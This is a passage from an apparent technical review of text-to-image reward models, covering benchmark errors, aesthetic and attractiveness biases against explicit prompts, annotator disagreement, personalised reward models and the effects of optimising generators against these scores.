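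GenEval is also imperfect because it relies on an object detector and CLIP. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) collected human judgements and found that GenEval scored recent generators as much as 17.7 points too low. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, a close relative of the generator used here, the error was 7.4 points. An error of that size could affect a 2-point lead in best-of-N if one scorer tends to choose images that the detector handles badly. It is unlikely to explain a 22-point gap in RL. The model trained with shared-image pairs also had the highest average on a second benchmark, T2I-CompBench.

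Su and colleagues used an automatic aesthetic score to check whether the images became less attractive. The score for Stable Diffusion was 6.42 with or without the shared-image pairs, and for a second generator, SANA, it fell from 6.50 to 6.41. No people rated the images, so whether users would prefer them is untested.

### The data, the formula and the added layer

The Bradley-Terry formula explains little of the lost accuracy in these experiments, which all kept it. Training on new data with the same output layer restored most of the lost accuracy, and reading the score from the probability of "Yes" with the same training data preserved most of that accuracy. Part of the weakness of scalar preference models therefore comes from their training data, which developers can change.

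The content of the new data mattered more than its pairing. Su and colleagues also trained Qwen3-2B on the preference pairs together with data from the same five sources, formatted as ordinary questions and answers. This raised the visual average from 78.4% to 82.2%, over half of the improvement from shared-image pairs, though preference accuracy fell to 65.2%. In best-of-N selection, the two versions were indistinguishable up to 16 images, and the version trained on shared-image pairs was about 1 point ahead at 50.

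*HPSv3++* supports the same conclusion but uses a different remedy. Its annotators compared two images for the same prompt, judging match to the text and looks separately. When the team moved HPSv3 to a newer VLM, Qwen3-VL-8B, and kept the old preference data, its accuracy on the text-matching pairs fell from 73.3% to 67.4%. Accuracy on looks also fell, so the stronger network helped with neither. Further training on the separately labelled pairs, still with the Bradley-Terry loss, raised text-matching accuracy to 79.8%. A second stage of training raised it to 88.1%, but that stage also changed the model and added no text-matching labels, so the last rise is weak evidence for the value of the labels.

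A generative judge does not automatically do better. UnifiedReward, which writes its scores as text and also learned from human preferences, averaged 77.2% on the caption tests, about the same as HPSv3. VQAScore, which uses the probability that a VLM without preference training answers "Yes", averaged 79.2%. Su and colleagues' scalar model beat both with 85.3%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B without preference training scored highest, at 89.4%, so a developer who only needs to check prompt faithfulness has little reason to train on preferences.

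Su and colleagues trained only VLMs of about 2 billion parameters, always on the same mixture of data, so they did not test how many shared-image pairs a larger VLM or a larger set of votes would need. If these pairs made up a quarter of the mixture, a dataset the size of Arena's, with 5 million votes, would need more than 1.5 million of them, about 40 times as many as Su and colleagues made.

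## Requests that go against average taste

Some users want a picture that most people would rate low, such as a blurred photograph, a poster in clashing colours, or a frightened or plain face. A scorer that favours good-looking images will often pick a faithful one when the prompt is ordinary, but for these requests, images that follow the prompt more closely look worse to most people.

The previous section split the score into an image-only part and a prompt-dependent part. A polished image that ignores the request scores higher than one that follows it whenever its lead in the image-only part is larger than the other image's lead in the prompt-dependent part.

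### Blur, bad light and clashing colours

Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested how often reward models make this mistake. Their position paper, *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML. An earlier version was titled *Aesthetic Alignment Risks Assimilation* (2025).

The test used 300 captions from COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs, and 12 visual qualities, including clarity, lighting, colour and emotion. Each caption was assigned two to four of these qualities at random. A VLM, Qwen3-VL-235B, rewrote the caption to ask for the "bad" version of each assigned quality, such as a blurred subject or muddy colours. A generator made one image from the original caption and one from the rewritten caption. Each scorer received both images with the rewritten caption, and was right if it gave the higher score to the image that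 fitted that caption better.

| Scorer | Trained on human preferences | Accuracy, leaving out ties |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP | No | 96.5% |
| CLIP | No | 91.3% |
| PickScore | Yes | 85.1% |
| HPS, the predecessor of HPSv2 | Yes | 83.5% |
| ImageReward | Yes | 76.2% |
| MPS, a preference model from 2024 | Yes | 70.6% |
| HPSv2.1, a later release of HPSv2 | Yes | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | Yes | 38.1% |

In one pair, HPSv3 scored the polished image 11.56 and the requested image 0.17. Under the plain Bradley-Terry formula, that gap means odds of about 88,000 to 1 that people would choose the polished image for that prompt. HPSv3's own variant of the formula gives less extreme odds.

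Guo and colleagues attribute HPSv3's low accuracy to preference training. A poor understanding of the prompts is probably not the cause. HPSv3 had the lowest accuracy here, but it had the highest average of the four preference models in Su and colleagues' caption tests. The prompts were also not too complicated, since CLIP and BLIP both did well despite being much smaller networks.

Training data may explain some of the differences between preference models. PickScore's voters judged images for their own prompts, so someone who asked for a blurred picture could vote for one. HPSv3's screened annotators had less reason to prefer a blurred image. But the models also use different networks, and no experiment has separated the two causes.

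With the original captions, HPSv3 gave polished images from Nano Banana, a closed Google generator, an average score of 12.1 and its deliberately degraded images 2.7. That gap is reasonable, since the original captions didn't specify blur or bad light. But when the caption does specify them, changing the caption has to close an average gap of more than nine points before the degraded image can score higher.

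The test has two weaknesses. Qwen3-VL-235B both wrote the rewritten caption and decided which image fitted it, and the check against human judgment was small. Guo and colleagues had 18 people judge 40 cases between them, and the model's choices matched their averaged answers 92.3% of the time, excluding ties. Errors in the labels could change the order of scorers that are a few points apart, but they are unlikely to account for HPSv3's result.

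The other weakness is that the requested image was nearly always the right answer. The paper reports F1 scores, which give no credit for correctly choosing the polished image. CLIP's F1 score and accuracy together imply that the requested image was right in roughly nine pairs out of ten or more, so a scorer that always chose the uglier image would have done very well. The test can reveal a scorer that favors polished images even when the prompt asks for something else, but it can't show that CLIP or BLIP would choose a sharp photograph when the user wants one.

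### Generators trained on common taste

Guo and colleagues also tested generators by having Qwen3-VL-235B judge, for each one, whether the image made from the rewritten caption fitted that caption better than the image made from the original caption did.

| Generator | Success rate | Variant tuned for aesthetics | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 56.0% | DanceFlux, trained with HPSv2.1 and CLIP | 36.3% |
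| Stable Diffusion XL | 71.7% | Playground 2.5 | 58.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 70.7% | Trained with PickScore | 68.7% |

The last difference is within sampling error. However, PickScore training did make the degraded images more polished, raising their average HPSv3 score with the original captions from 6.5 to 10.7. The success rate did not reflect this because even a slight advantage over the ordinary image counts as a success.

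Tuning to a particular taste doesn't always cause the problem. Flux Krea, which the company Krea tuned to its own taste, succeeded 78.3% of the time. It started from a rawer version of FLUX than FLUX.1-dev, which may explain much of the difference. Nano Banana succeeded 99.0% of the time, so a generator can follow these prompts.

Guo and colleagues also gave Flux Krea and DanceFlux a degraded image that Nano Banana had made correctly, and had them redraw it with the same rewritten caption. Both models made the image more conventional, and its HPSv3 score rose by 2.2 points with Flux Krea and 3.1 with DanceFlux.

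### Anger, sadness and real art

To isolate emotion, Guo and colleagues had Nano Banana make an image expressing happiness, then edit it to show anger, fear or sadness while keeping everything else the same. They gave the scorers a prompt asking for the negative emotion. The table shows how often each scorer rated the matching image higher. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Scorer | Anger | Fear | Sadness |
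|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 96% | 79% | 95% |
| HPSv2 | 70% | 64% | 88% |
| ImageReward | 55% | 49% | 77% |
| HPSv3 | 19% | 32% | 44% |

HPSv3 gave the happy image the higher score about four times out of five when the prompt asked for anger. This is stronger evidence than the test with degraded images because the two images differ in little besides the expression, so technical quality is unlikely to explain the scores unless the editing left flaws.

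Guo and colleagues then used reward models to score real art. HPSv3 gave Henri Matisse's 1904 painting *Luxe, Calme et Volupté* 1.73 with a prompt that named its style, Fauvism, while typical attractive images score around 15. Some reward models scored about 10,000 artworks from the LAPIS dataset below images from early generators such as Stable Diffusion 1.4. HPSv3 also gave low scores to professional photographs that deliberately break aesthetic rules, which on average rank below the output of many AI models.

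These results are harder to interpret than the paired tests. The artworks and photographs had different prompts from the AI images, and Bradley-Terry training doesn't make scores comparable across prompts. Most of the scorers had also been trained on AI images, so real paintings were unlike their training data. Guo and colleagues reply that the cause makes no difference to a generator, because training to raise the score will discourage any style that scores low. In group-relative training, this holds only if images with less of the style score higher than others in their group. If every image in a group is equally Fauvist, for example, the low scores cancel out and training doesn't move the generator away from Fauvism.

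### Attractive faces

Facial attractiveness seems to account for a good deal of the bias in pictures of people. Harvey Mannering, Zhiwu Huang and Adam Prügel-Bennett of the University of Southampton examine this in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, starting with human judgements like those used to train reward models.

In a study by Mannering and colleagues, 47 participants each ranked 20 sets of four faces. They believed that AI had generated every face, but two in each set were real photographs. They also rated each face's attractiveness from 0 to 100. To keep flaws in the AI images from affecting the results, the researchers compared only the two real photographs in each set. Participants tended to give the higher rank to the face they found more attractive, both when asked to judge image fidelity or quality (p = 0.0018) and when asked for their aesthetic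 preference (p = 0.0006).

The effect was stronger with the second instruction (p = 0.028). These figures make chance an unlikely explanation, but they don't measure the size of the effect. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so their rankings may have influenced their ratings.

Leaderboards such as Arena's use such votes to calculate Elo ratings, which apply the Bradley-Terry formula on a different scale. To see how much attractiveness could matter, Mannering and colleagues took the less attractive real faces (average rating 34.1) and the more attractive AI faces (67.9) from their study and replayed the participants' choices in random order 10,000 times. The AI faces finished about 124 Elo points ahead on average, equivalent to winning roughly 67% of comparisons. When they instead paired more attractive real faces (63.5) with less attractive AI faces (53.7), the real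 faces led by only 12 points.

Mannering and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation doesn't measure the bias in any actual leaderboard. The AI faces that people found most attractive probably also had the fewest visible flaws, so some of the 124-point lead may reflect image quality.

The reward models were tested on edited versions of 100 portraits. A diffusion autoencoder, a network that can strengthen or weaken one facial attribute at a time, made four edits of each portrait for each of 40 attributes, or 16,000 images in all. The reward models scored every image with the caption "a photo of a face". The table shows the correlation between the strength of the "attractive" edit and the score.

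| Preference model | Correlation with attractiveness | Rank among the 40 attributes |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | 1 |
| PickScore | 0.64 | 1 |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | 1 |
| MPS | 0.49 | 1 |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | 4 |

The edits may have changed more than attractiveness, since the software can also alter related traits such as apparent age. On real, unedited photographs, HPSv3's scores had a correlation of 0.35 with human labels of attractiveness in each of two datasets, which accounts for about 12% of the variation in scores.

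More detailed captions, written by a language model, generally weakened the link between attractiveness and score, and removed it for ImageReward. Mannering and colleagues suggest that ImageReward is less biased because its annotators' instructions stressed fidelity and match to the prompt over personal taste. This explanation fits the effect of wording in their study. But ImageReward was less accurate than PickScore on Guo and colleagues' degraded images, so a model with a weaker bias towards attractive faces doesn't necessarily handle other unusual requests better.

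### When the prompt asks for a plain face

A bias towards attractive faces might do little harm if a prompt for an unattractive face could reverse it. Mannering and colleagues tested whether it could, using ReNO, which adjusts the starting noise to raise a reward model's score without changing the generator's weights. With HPSv2.1 as the reward model, they made 5,000 images with each generator from the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face".

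After 20 adjustments, the average attractiveness of faces from the generator PixArt-α rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the HPSv2.1 score rose from 0.284 to 0.348. Although HPSv2.1 received the prompt as input, it gave higher scores to images that no longer matched the prompt. With another generator, SDXL-Turbo, attractiveness rose from 0.49 to 0.69. The attractiveness figures come from a network that was trained on human labels and agreed with 81% of the labels held back for testing. The network is too unreliable for judging single faces, but its errors are unlikely to explain a shift as large as PixArt-α's.

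Apparent gender and age also changed. In a smaller test with 300 PixArt-α images and three prompts, an automatic classifier found that 61 faces changed from male to female and 3 from female to male. Nearly all the faces whose apparent age changed looked younger.

### Attempts to remove the bias

The wording result suggests one remedy, which is to ask annotators about image quality instead of aesthetic preference. This reduces the bias in new data but doesn't remove it. For existing reward models, Mannering and colleagues correct the score afterwards:

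$$\hat S = S + \beta_0 A + \beta_1$$

Here $S$ is the original score, $A$ is the face's predicted attractiveness and $\hat S$ is the corrected score. They choose $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ to minimise

$$\|S-\hat S\|^2 + \lambda\, I(A;\hat S)$$

The first term keeps the corrected scores close to the originals. The second is the mutual information between attractiveness and the corrected score, which is zero when they are statistically independent. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms.

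They fitted the correction on 1,000 images and tested it on another 9,000, separately for each combination of four reward models and five generators. For HPSv3 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation between attractiveness and score fell from 0.33 to 0.09. Across all 20 combinations, the correlation after correction ranged from −0.01 to 0.11.

The method takes little computation, but it solves only part of the problem. Within a group of images for one prompt, $\beta_1$ cancels, so the correction is a fixed deduction for each unit of attractiveness. It can offset an unwanted bonus for attractive faces when the prompt doesn't mention looks, which is the case it was designed for, but it can't adapt to a prompt that asks for a plain face. Mannering and colleagues don't report training a generator against the corrected scores or checking how well those scores still predict human choices.

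Guo and colleagues instead tried a remedy in the generator, negative guidance, which steers an image away from listed qualities. A user who wants blur, for example, can list sharp focus as a quality to avoid. This sometimes produced better results than Nano Banana, but only when the list and settings were carefully tuned. The user has to do extra work to get what the prompt already asked for, and the reward model stays the same.

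### A fault, or a sensible default?

Guo and colleagues accept that a population has an average taste in a statistical sense, but they object to letting it override what a user explicitly asks for. They compare this to a pineapple sorter that throws out sour fruit even when the customer ordered sour fruit. On their project page, they write that following the instruction should come before general taste.

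Guo and colleagues also question whose interests average taste serves. A company may prefer cheerful, polished pictures because they protect its reputation, while a user may need a disturbing one. In one example, five generators received a prompt for an anti-war image showing the horror of war. DanceFlux made a clean picture with an inappropriately warm feeling, and it got the highest HPSv3 score, 15.0. Nano Banana's image, which they considered properly critical, got 11.9. They argue that such scoring works as a form of censorship even if no one intended it. They did not measure how critical an image is, so this part of their case rests on examples.

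A 2026 workshop paper, *We Built a Salon, We Called It Alignment*, makes the broader objection that a reward model trained on Parisian taste in the 1860s would have scored Manet's *Olympia* below the academic average, and that rejection by current taste has historically been a condition for new artistic movements. Better instruction-following wouldn't answer this objection, because a new style can emerge without anyone asking for it. But the objection gives developers little to work with, because most pictures that people dislike do not start a movement.

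Defenders of preference models can reply that most prompts leave the look of the image open. Someone who asks for a portrait of a doctor rarely wants it blurred or badly lit, so defaulting to common taste will suit most users. These models are also meant to predict that taste. Ban and colleagues say their preference reward captures overall human preference and does not explicitly monitor whether an image follows the prompt. They use other parts of the reward to check that.

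Some developers want a bias towards attractive faces. In *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a separate reward for portraits because they found general aesthetic scoring inadequate for pictures of people. They used human ratings that covered facial attractiveness and realistic skin and hair, so if this reward correlates with attractiveness, it is working as intended. They also trained an alignment reward that measures only whether the image matches the prompt, regardless of its aesthetics.

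The defence is convincing for prompts that leave the look open, but much weaker for explicit requests. HPSv3 takes the prompt as input, and its annotators were supposed to consider how well each image matched it. If the model scores a happy picture above an angry one when the user asked for an angry one, it fails at part of its task. A separate reward for prompt faithfulness helps only if it has enough weight to offset the polished image's higher score.

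Prompts that don't mention looks raise a harder disagreement. Mannering and colleagues want scores to depend on attractiveness only when the prompt asks for it. But if voters do prefer attractive faces, a score that ignores attractiveness will predict their votes less well. That loss of accuracy is worth accepting if the score is meant to measure image quality, as a leaderboard's readers may assume, but not if its purpose is to please the person who wrote the prompt. Mannering and colleagues also cite research linking idealised faces in the media to dissatisfaction with one's own body. That harm falls on people who see the pictures later, and the votes don't reflect their interests.

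### Would a generative judge do better?

Neither study tested a generative judge as a reward model, so any advantage for judges on these requests is unproven. Mannering and colleagues tested CLIP, a predictor of aesthetic ratings, and the five preference models in the table. HPSv3 is built on a VLM, but it is still a scalar preference model.

Guo and colleagues used VLMs to compare images, but only to create and check the labels. GPT-5-Chat agreed with Qwen3-VL-235B's labels 85.3% of the time, almost the same rate as PickScore, although its ties were counted as choices of the polished image. Qwen's 92.3% agreement with people is more encouraging, but it comes from a very small sample. Both comparisons covered only which image matched the prompt better, and a judge that also scores beauty could bring the bias back.

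There are reasons to expect judges to do better. NVIDIA instructs its judge not to penalise blur when the prompt asks for it, and a checklist could include a question about whether the face looks frightened. But VLMs respond to attractiveness even without training on image preferences. Gulati, D'Incà and colleagues (2025), in *Beauty and the Bias*, showed seven open VLMs photographs of 462 people, each with and without a beauty filter. The VLMs had to choose between two descriptions of the person, such as "confident" or "insecure", in 91 scenarios.

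The filter changed the pattern of answers in 86.2% of scenarios on average. In 94.8% of the relevant scenarios, the VLMs were more likely to attribute positive traits to attractive people. These percentages measure how often effects occurred, not their size, and none of the questions concerned image quality. Still, a judge built on one of these VLMs could show a similar bias in its scores, especially if it is instructed to give an overall impression.

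Developers can also train the bias into a judge on purpose. The portrait reward in the Qwen report is a generative judge in form, a VLM that reasons in writing and scores one image at a time, but its training rewards attractiveness. A useful test of judges would repeat Guo and colleagues' comparisons with human labels and use both captions for each pair. To pass, a judge would have to choose the blurred photograph for one caption and the sharp one for the other.

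## When people disagree about the same image

Someone who wants a blurred photograph can say so in the prompt. More often, the prompt doesn't state such preferences, and two people who typed the same words would pick different images. A scalar preference model gives each image the same score for both people.

### One score for a divided public

Suppose a prompt has two good results, image A in warm colours and image B in cool ones. When people compare them, 60% of the public choose A nine times in ten, and the other 40% choose B nine times in ten. A's share of the votes is

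$$0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.58$$

The Bradley-Terry gap that fits this vote is $\log(0.58/0.42)$, or about 0.32. This doesn't match the preferences of either group, since the right gap is 2.2 in favour of A for the larger group and 2.2 in favour of B for the smaller one.

Best-of-N keeps the highest score, so it returns A whenever the batch contains one, however small the gap. RL comes close to the same result. If training fully optimises the expected reward minus the drift penalty, the generator ends up with

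$$p(x|c) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(x|c)\,e^{r(x,c)/\beta}$$

Suppose the generator made A and B equally often before training, and $\beta$ is 0.1. After training, the odds of A are $e^{3.2}$, or about 25 to 1, so the generator makes A about 96% of the time. With $\beta = 1$ it would make A 58% of the time, the same as A's share of the vote, and smaller values of $\beta$ push that figure toward 100%.

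This also makes it harder to find B by trying again. Before training, a user who asked for four images had a 94% chance of getting at least one B. After training, the chance is about 14%.

Averaging is still reasonable if everyone has to see the same picture, or if nothing is known about the user, because A pleases more people. But always returning A gives a random person the image they would have chosen only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Giving each group its own favourite would raise that to 90%.

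### Taste or carelessness

A vote of 58% to 42% can also come from people who all have the same taste. Suppose everyone prefers A, but the annotators click at random 84% of the time. A gets 16% of the votes from careful judgements and 42% from random ones, for a total of 58%. Two annotators would agree about 51% of the time whether the split came from different tastes or from random clicks.

Asking the same person twice would help distinguish the two explanations. People in the divided public would repeat their earlier choice 82% of the time, compared with only 51% for the careless annotators. Developers could also check whether a person's choices between other images help predict their choice between these. However, preference datasets often lack the information for such checks. In the HPSv2 training set, for example, a single annotator ranked each group of images.

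More votes or better annotators would correct for carelessness, but if people's tastes differ, collecting more votes only gives a more precise estimate of the 58%.

Research on language models suggests that taste and ambiguity cause more disagreement than carelessness does. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) sorted the sources of disagreement in text preference datasets into ten categories in *Diverging Preferences*. Most disagreements came from factors such as underspecified requests and response style rather than simple noise. The proportions could differ for images, though a short image prompt also leaves a lot unspecified.

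### How agreement limits accuracy

Disagreement limits preference accuracy. If a share $p$ of people prefer A, a scorer that ignores who is choosing can match at most a share $\max(p, 1-p)$ of their choices. In the example above, even a perfect scalar model would be right only 58% of the time.

Datasets usually report how often two annotators agree, which for one pair of images is $p^2+(1-p)^2$. If the average agreement is $a$, the best possible accuracy $m$ lies within

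$$a \;\le\; m \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

The upper limit applies if every pair is equally contested, and the lower limit if people are either unanimous or evenly split on each pair. The table applies the formula to two test sets, using the agreement that Xu and colleagues report for ImageReward and that Wu and colleagues report for HPSv2.

| Test set | Two annotators agree | Best possible accuracy | Accuracy of HPSv3 |
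|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 65.3% | 65.3% to 77.7% | 66.8% |
| HPSv2 | 78.1% | 78.1% to 87.5% | 85.4% |

On the HPSv2 test set, a single annotator agreed with the annotators' averaged ranking 85.0% of the time. HPSv3 therefore predicts individual choices about as well as that averaged ranking does, so better scalar models can improve little on this test set. On ImageReward, HPSv3 might be close to the limit or 11 points below it. The agreement estimate is also rough, with a reported spread of 5.6 points. Xu and colleagues took their test prompts from annotators who agreed more often with the researchers, so agreement on the test set may be higher.

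Knowing the guidelines better does not seem to remove the disagreement. The ImageReward researchers agreed with one another on 71.2% of pairs, with a spread of 11.1 points.

Agreement also depends on which images people compare. In the HPSv2 test set, it ranged from 61.6% to 93.1% across pairs of generators and was lower when the two generators were of similar quality. Annotators agreed on 93.1% of comparisons between Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the much weaker GLIDE, but on only 65.2% of those between Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0. In RL, all the images in a group come from one generator, so many comparisons are probably between images of similar quality. A scorer's average accuracy on a mixed test set may therefore overstate how well it can serve individual users during training.

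### What HPSv3's filters remove

HPSv3's developers filtered out disagreement. Their entrance test compared annotators' choices with those of professional artists. This excludes careless people, but it can also exclude a careful person whose taste consistently differs from the artists'. The artists themselves reached 80% agreement.

Ma and colleagues set a 95% threshold for training pairs, although they give 90% where they introduce the dataset. If the 95% refers to the share of annotators who chose the same image, the vote must be unanimous, because no pair had more than 19 annotators and one dissenter among 19 lowers the share to 94.7%. Even with the minimum of nine annotators, people drawn from the divided public would all choose the same image less than 1% of the time, so the comparison between A and B would almost never reach the training set.

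HPSv3 still scores A and B, but it has to extrapolate from pairs on which people agreed. The filter did not apply to Midjourney users' choices, so differences in taste remain in that part of the data. But HPSv3 receives no information about who made each choice, so it can only average over these differences.

It is hard to tell whether the higher average agreement in Ma and colleagues' dataset reflects better annotation, as they claim. They report 59.9% agreement for the HPSv2 dataset, while Wu and colleagues' own figure for its test set is 78.1%, so the two papers evidently measure agreement differently. The newer dataset also covers a wider range of quality, which may raise agreement by making pairs easier to judge.

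HPSv3 predicts a spread for each image's score, which Ma and colleagues designed to absorb "uncertainty or errors" in the annotators' labels. This design treats disagreement as a defect in the data. A wide spread doesn't show that one group likes the image and another dislikes it.

The average also depends on who was asked. Only 7 of the 57 people who worked on the HPSv2 dataset were 35 or older, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that such a small group may have biased it.

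### Predicting one person's ratings

A personalised reward model takes information about the user as an extra input, so it can prefer image A for one person and image B for another. *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a model and a dataset for it, both named PAMELA. About 200 people gave some 70,000 ratings to 5,077 images from two recent generators, FLUX.2 and Nano Banana. Fifteen people rated each image on a sliding scale from bad to excellent.

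The model combines an encoding of the image and prompt with the user's demographic details, such as age and experience with art. During training, it also learns a vector for each user that captures tastes the demographic details don't explain. A new user has no such vector, so the software builds one from 15 images that the person has rated. It first computes a profile

$$\mathbf{p}_u = \frac{\sum_i r_{ui}\,\mathbf{v}_i}{\sum_i r_{ui}}$$

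where $\mathbf{v}_i$ is the encoding of image $i$ and $r_{ui}$ is user $u$'s rating of it. Images that the person liked count for more. The software then finds the five training users with the most similar profiles and blends their vectors, giving the closest matches the most weight.

Maerten and colleagues tested this on 27 new users. The figures show how often each model ranked two images correctly, judged first against each user's own ratings and then against the public's average ratings.

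| Model | Individual users | Public average |
|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 59.8% | 57.6% |
| HPSv3 | 64.3% | 67.7% |
| PAMELA | 66.3% | 68.0% |

PAMELA leads HPSv3 by 2 points for individuals but by only 0.3 for the average, which suggests that personal information accounts for most of the gain. But PAMELA was trained on ratings from the same dataset, and HPSv3 was not. A version of PAMELA trained on the same ratings without user information would be a fairer comparison for individual users.

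Pairs on which users disagree are a stricter test. If one user prefers A and another prefers B, a score shared by all users is right for one and wrong for the other, so its accuracy can't exceed 50%. PAMELA was right 61.4% of the time for users seen in training and 55.2% for new users, so it captures some differences in taste but learns only a little about a new user from 15 ratings. The user profile may be part of the problem, because even images the user disliked add to it. The profile therefore partly reflects which 15 images the user happened to see.

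Some apparent disagreement is also noise in the ratings. A slider rarely produces exact ties, so the test counts even a tiny difference as a preference. When Maerten and colleagues left out pairs of images that a user had rated within about one step of each other, PAMELA's accuracy rose to nearly 80%.

They also checked whether people notice the benefit. A language model rewrote 18 prompts over several rounds, keeping the version whose image got the highest predicted rating for one of six users. Those users then made 7,650 comparisons of the results without knowing how they were made.

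| Images compared | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Optimised for the viewer | 1065 |
| Optimised for another of the six users | 1038 |
| Not optimised | 1016 |
| Optimised for HPSv3 | 959 |

An image optimised for the viewer would beat one optimised for someone else about 54% of the time, and the unoptimised image about 57% of the time. So nearly half of the improvement over the unoptimised image did not depend on whose taste the software used. All six users were in PAMELA's training data, so the benefit for a new user with 15 ratings is probably smaller.

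### Inferring a person's reasons

PAMELA represents taste as a list of numbers, which neither the user nor the developer can read. Lee, Heo and Lee (2025), in *Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation*, developed a generative judge, PIGReward, that describes it in words. It uses two fine-tuned copies of Qwen2-VL-7B:

1. One copy looks at each of the user's past choices and writes an explanation of why the person might have preferred that image.
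2. The other reads these explanations together with a new prompt and two new images, and writes criteria suited to this user.
3. It scores both images on every criterion, adds up the scores and picks the image with the higher total.

If a user's past choices favour natural light and plain backgrounds, the criteria might include realism and simplicity. Another user could get different criteria for the same pair. The explanations are guesses, because the users supplied only their choices.

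To test the method, Lee and colleagues built PIGBench, a benchmark of 75 user records. Each person ranked sets of four images made from different elaborations of one short prompt. The table gives accuracy on PIGBench and on pairs from Pick-a-Pic, the dataset used to train PickScore.

| Judge | Sees the user's past choices | Pick-a-Pic | PIGBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedReward | No | 48.5% | 67.9% |
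| Qwen2-VL-7B | Yes | 61.5% | 54.7% |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 46.9% | 64.2% |
| PIGReward | Yes | 63.8% | 84.9% |

PIGReward has a large lead on PIGBench, but the test is small. The reported percentages are consistent with a set of about 106 pairs, which would give PIGReward's score a standard error of about 3.5 points. Lee and colleagues also removed sets of images that were unlikely to divide people, so PIGBench measures how much personalisation helps when tastes differ strongly. On Pick-a-Pic, PIGReward was only 2 points better than the same VLM without fine-tuning.

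Its lead over scalar models is less certain, because some of the reported baselines are implausible. HPSv2 scores 6.7% on Pick-a-Pic when ties are left out, although guessing between two images should give about 50%. The comparisons among VLMs that saw the same past choices are more trustworthy. The untrained Qwen2-VL-7B did little better than chance on PIGBench, which indicates that showing a judge someone's history is not enough.

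Personal rewards are also harder to use in training than one shared by all users. Both teams used theirs to improve prompts and left the image generator's weights unchanged. Training a large generator with RL separately for each user would probably cost too much.

### Stating the criterion in words

A user could also tell the judge what matters, which would not require a history of choices. *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models can follow such a statement. Each test item has a prompt, two outputs and a criterion written by an annotator. The reward model has to choose the better output by that criterion or mark a tie. The benchmark has 3,725 items and covers text, audio, video and 3D objects as well as images.

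On image generation, the best score belonged to HPSv2, which was built to predict general preference, not to follow instructions.

| Reward model | With ties | Without ties |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 63.9% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 62.5% | 71.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 61.7% | 70.8% |
| PickScore | 60.1% | 69.6% |
| GPT-4o | 59.3% | 69.6% |

The figures with ties slightly favour the scalar models, because Jin, Yuan and colleagues chose the tie threshold that gave each scalar model its highest accuracy. HPSv2 also leads without ties, but by margins that sampling error could explain. The VLMs in the table date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

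HPSv2's result suggests that the image that was better by the stated criterion was usually also the one most people would prefer, so a model could score well without using the criterion. Jin, Yuan and colleagues' own training experiment also suggests this. They trained two scalar models, one on ordinary preferences alone and one on those preferences plus examples with written criteria. The added examples raised accuracy across the whole benchmark from 58.7% to 65.4%, mostly through gains on text tasks. Accuracy on image generation did not improve; it was 59.1% without the added examples and 58.4% with them.

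The benchmark is therefore weak evidence that reward models can follow a personal criterion for images. A better test would use each pair twice with opposing criteria, such as "more realistic" and "more like a painting", so that a model with one fixed preference would score 50%.

People also disagreed when the criterion was stated. Three doctoral students in computer science labelled the items, and Jin, Yuan and colleagues discarded 15% of the original samples, or about a fifth of those with usable criteria, because the students could not agree. Like HPSv3's training set, the benchmark leaves out the most contested cases.

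### A judge's own average

A generative judge given only the prompt and the image still produces one score for everyone. In the earlier example, training against it would again push the generator towards A or B, depending on the judge's training data and on whoever wrote its instruction. The judge's choice might not match the majority's taste, whereas a vote at least establishes that 58% chose A. Zhang and colleagues found that both Bradley-Terry reward models and language models used to judge text failed to account for divided opinion.

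Developers can give a judge different instructions for different users, but this helps only if the instructions describe what each user wants and the judge follows them.

Some judges, such as Z-Reward, output probabilities for several scores. These probabilities describe the model's uncertainty about its answer, not the range of opinions among people. Suppose half the public gives an image 5 out of 5 and the other half gives it 1. A judge trained on average ratings should learn to put nearly all its probability on 3, a score that no one gave. Conversely, a judge that can't distinguish a hand with five fingers from one with six may spread its probability from 1 to 5, even if every person who looked closely would give the image a 2. Asking the judge the same question ten times samples the same uncertainty, so the spread of its answers doesn't measure disagreement among people either.

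Developers could train a judge on individual ratings instead of averages, so that its probabilities approximate the spread of opinion among the raters. If half the raters gave an image a 1 and half gave it a 5, the judge would then assign each score a probability of 0.5. But if the reward is the expected score, the image still gets a 3, the same as an image that everyone finds mediocre.

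## What happens when the generator is optimised against the score

On a fixed test set, a scorer's mistake produces one wrong ranking. In RL, the generator changes in response to the scores, so its images drift towards whatever the scorer overrates. A flaw that is rare in ordinary images can then appear in most of the generator's output.

### One generator, four rewards

Hong and colleagues trained the 1- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Janus-Pro against four rewards, for about 3,000 steps each:

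- HPSv2, which the paper calls HPS
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks for the requested objects
- ORM, a VLM fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt, which scores by the probability of its answer
- HPSv2 and Grounding DINO together

Of the eight automatic measures tracked during training, each run mainly raised those closest to its own reward. With HPSv2 as the reward, the HPSv2 and aesthetic scores rose while object accuracy and match to the prompt fell, and the smaller model's results began to collapse soon after 1,200 steps. With the detector or ORM as the reward, object accuracy rose while the measures of preference, aesthetics and distortion got worse. PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward were not used as rewards, and none of them rose consistently in any run.

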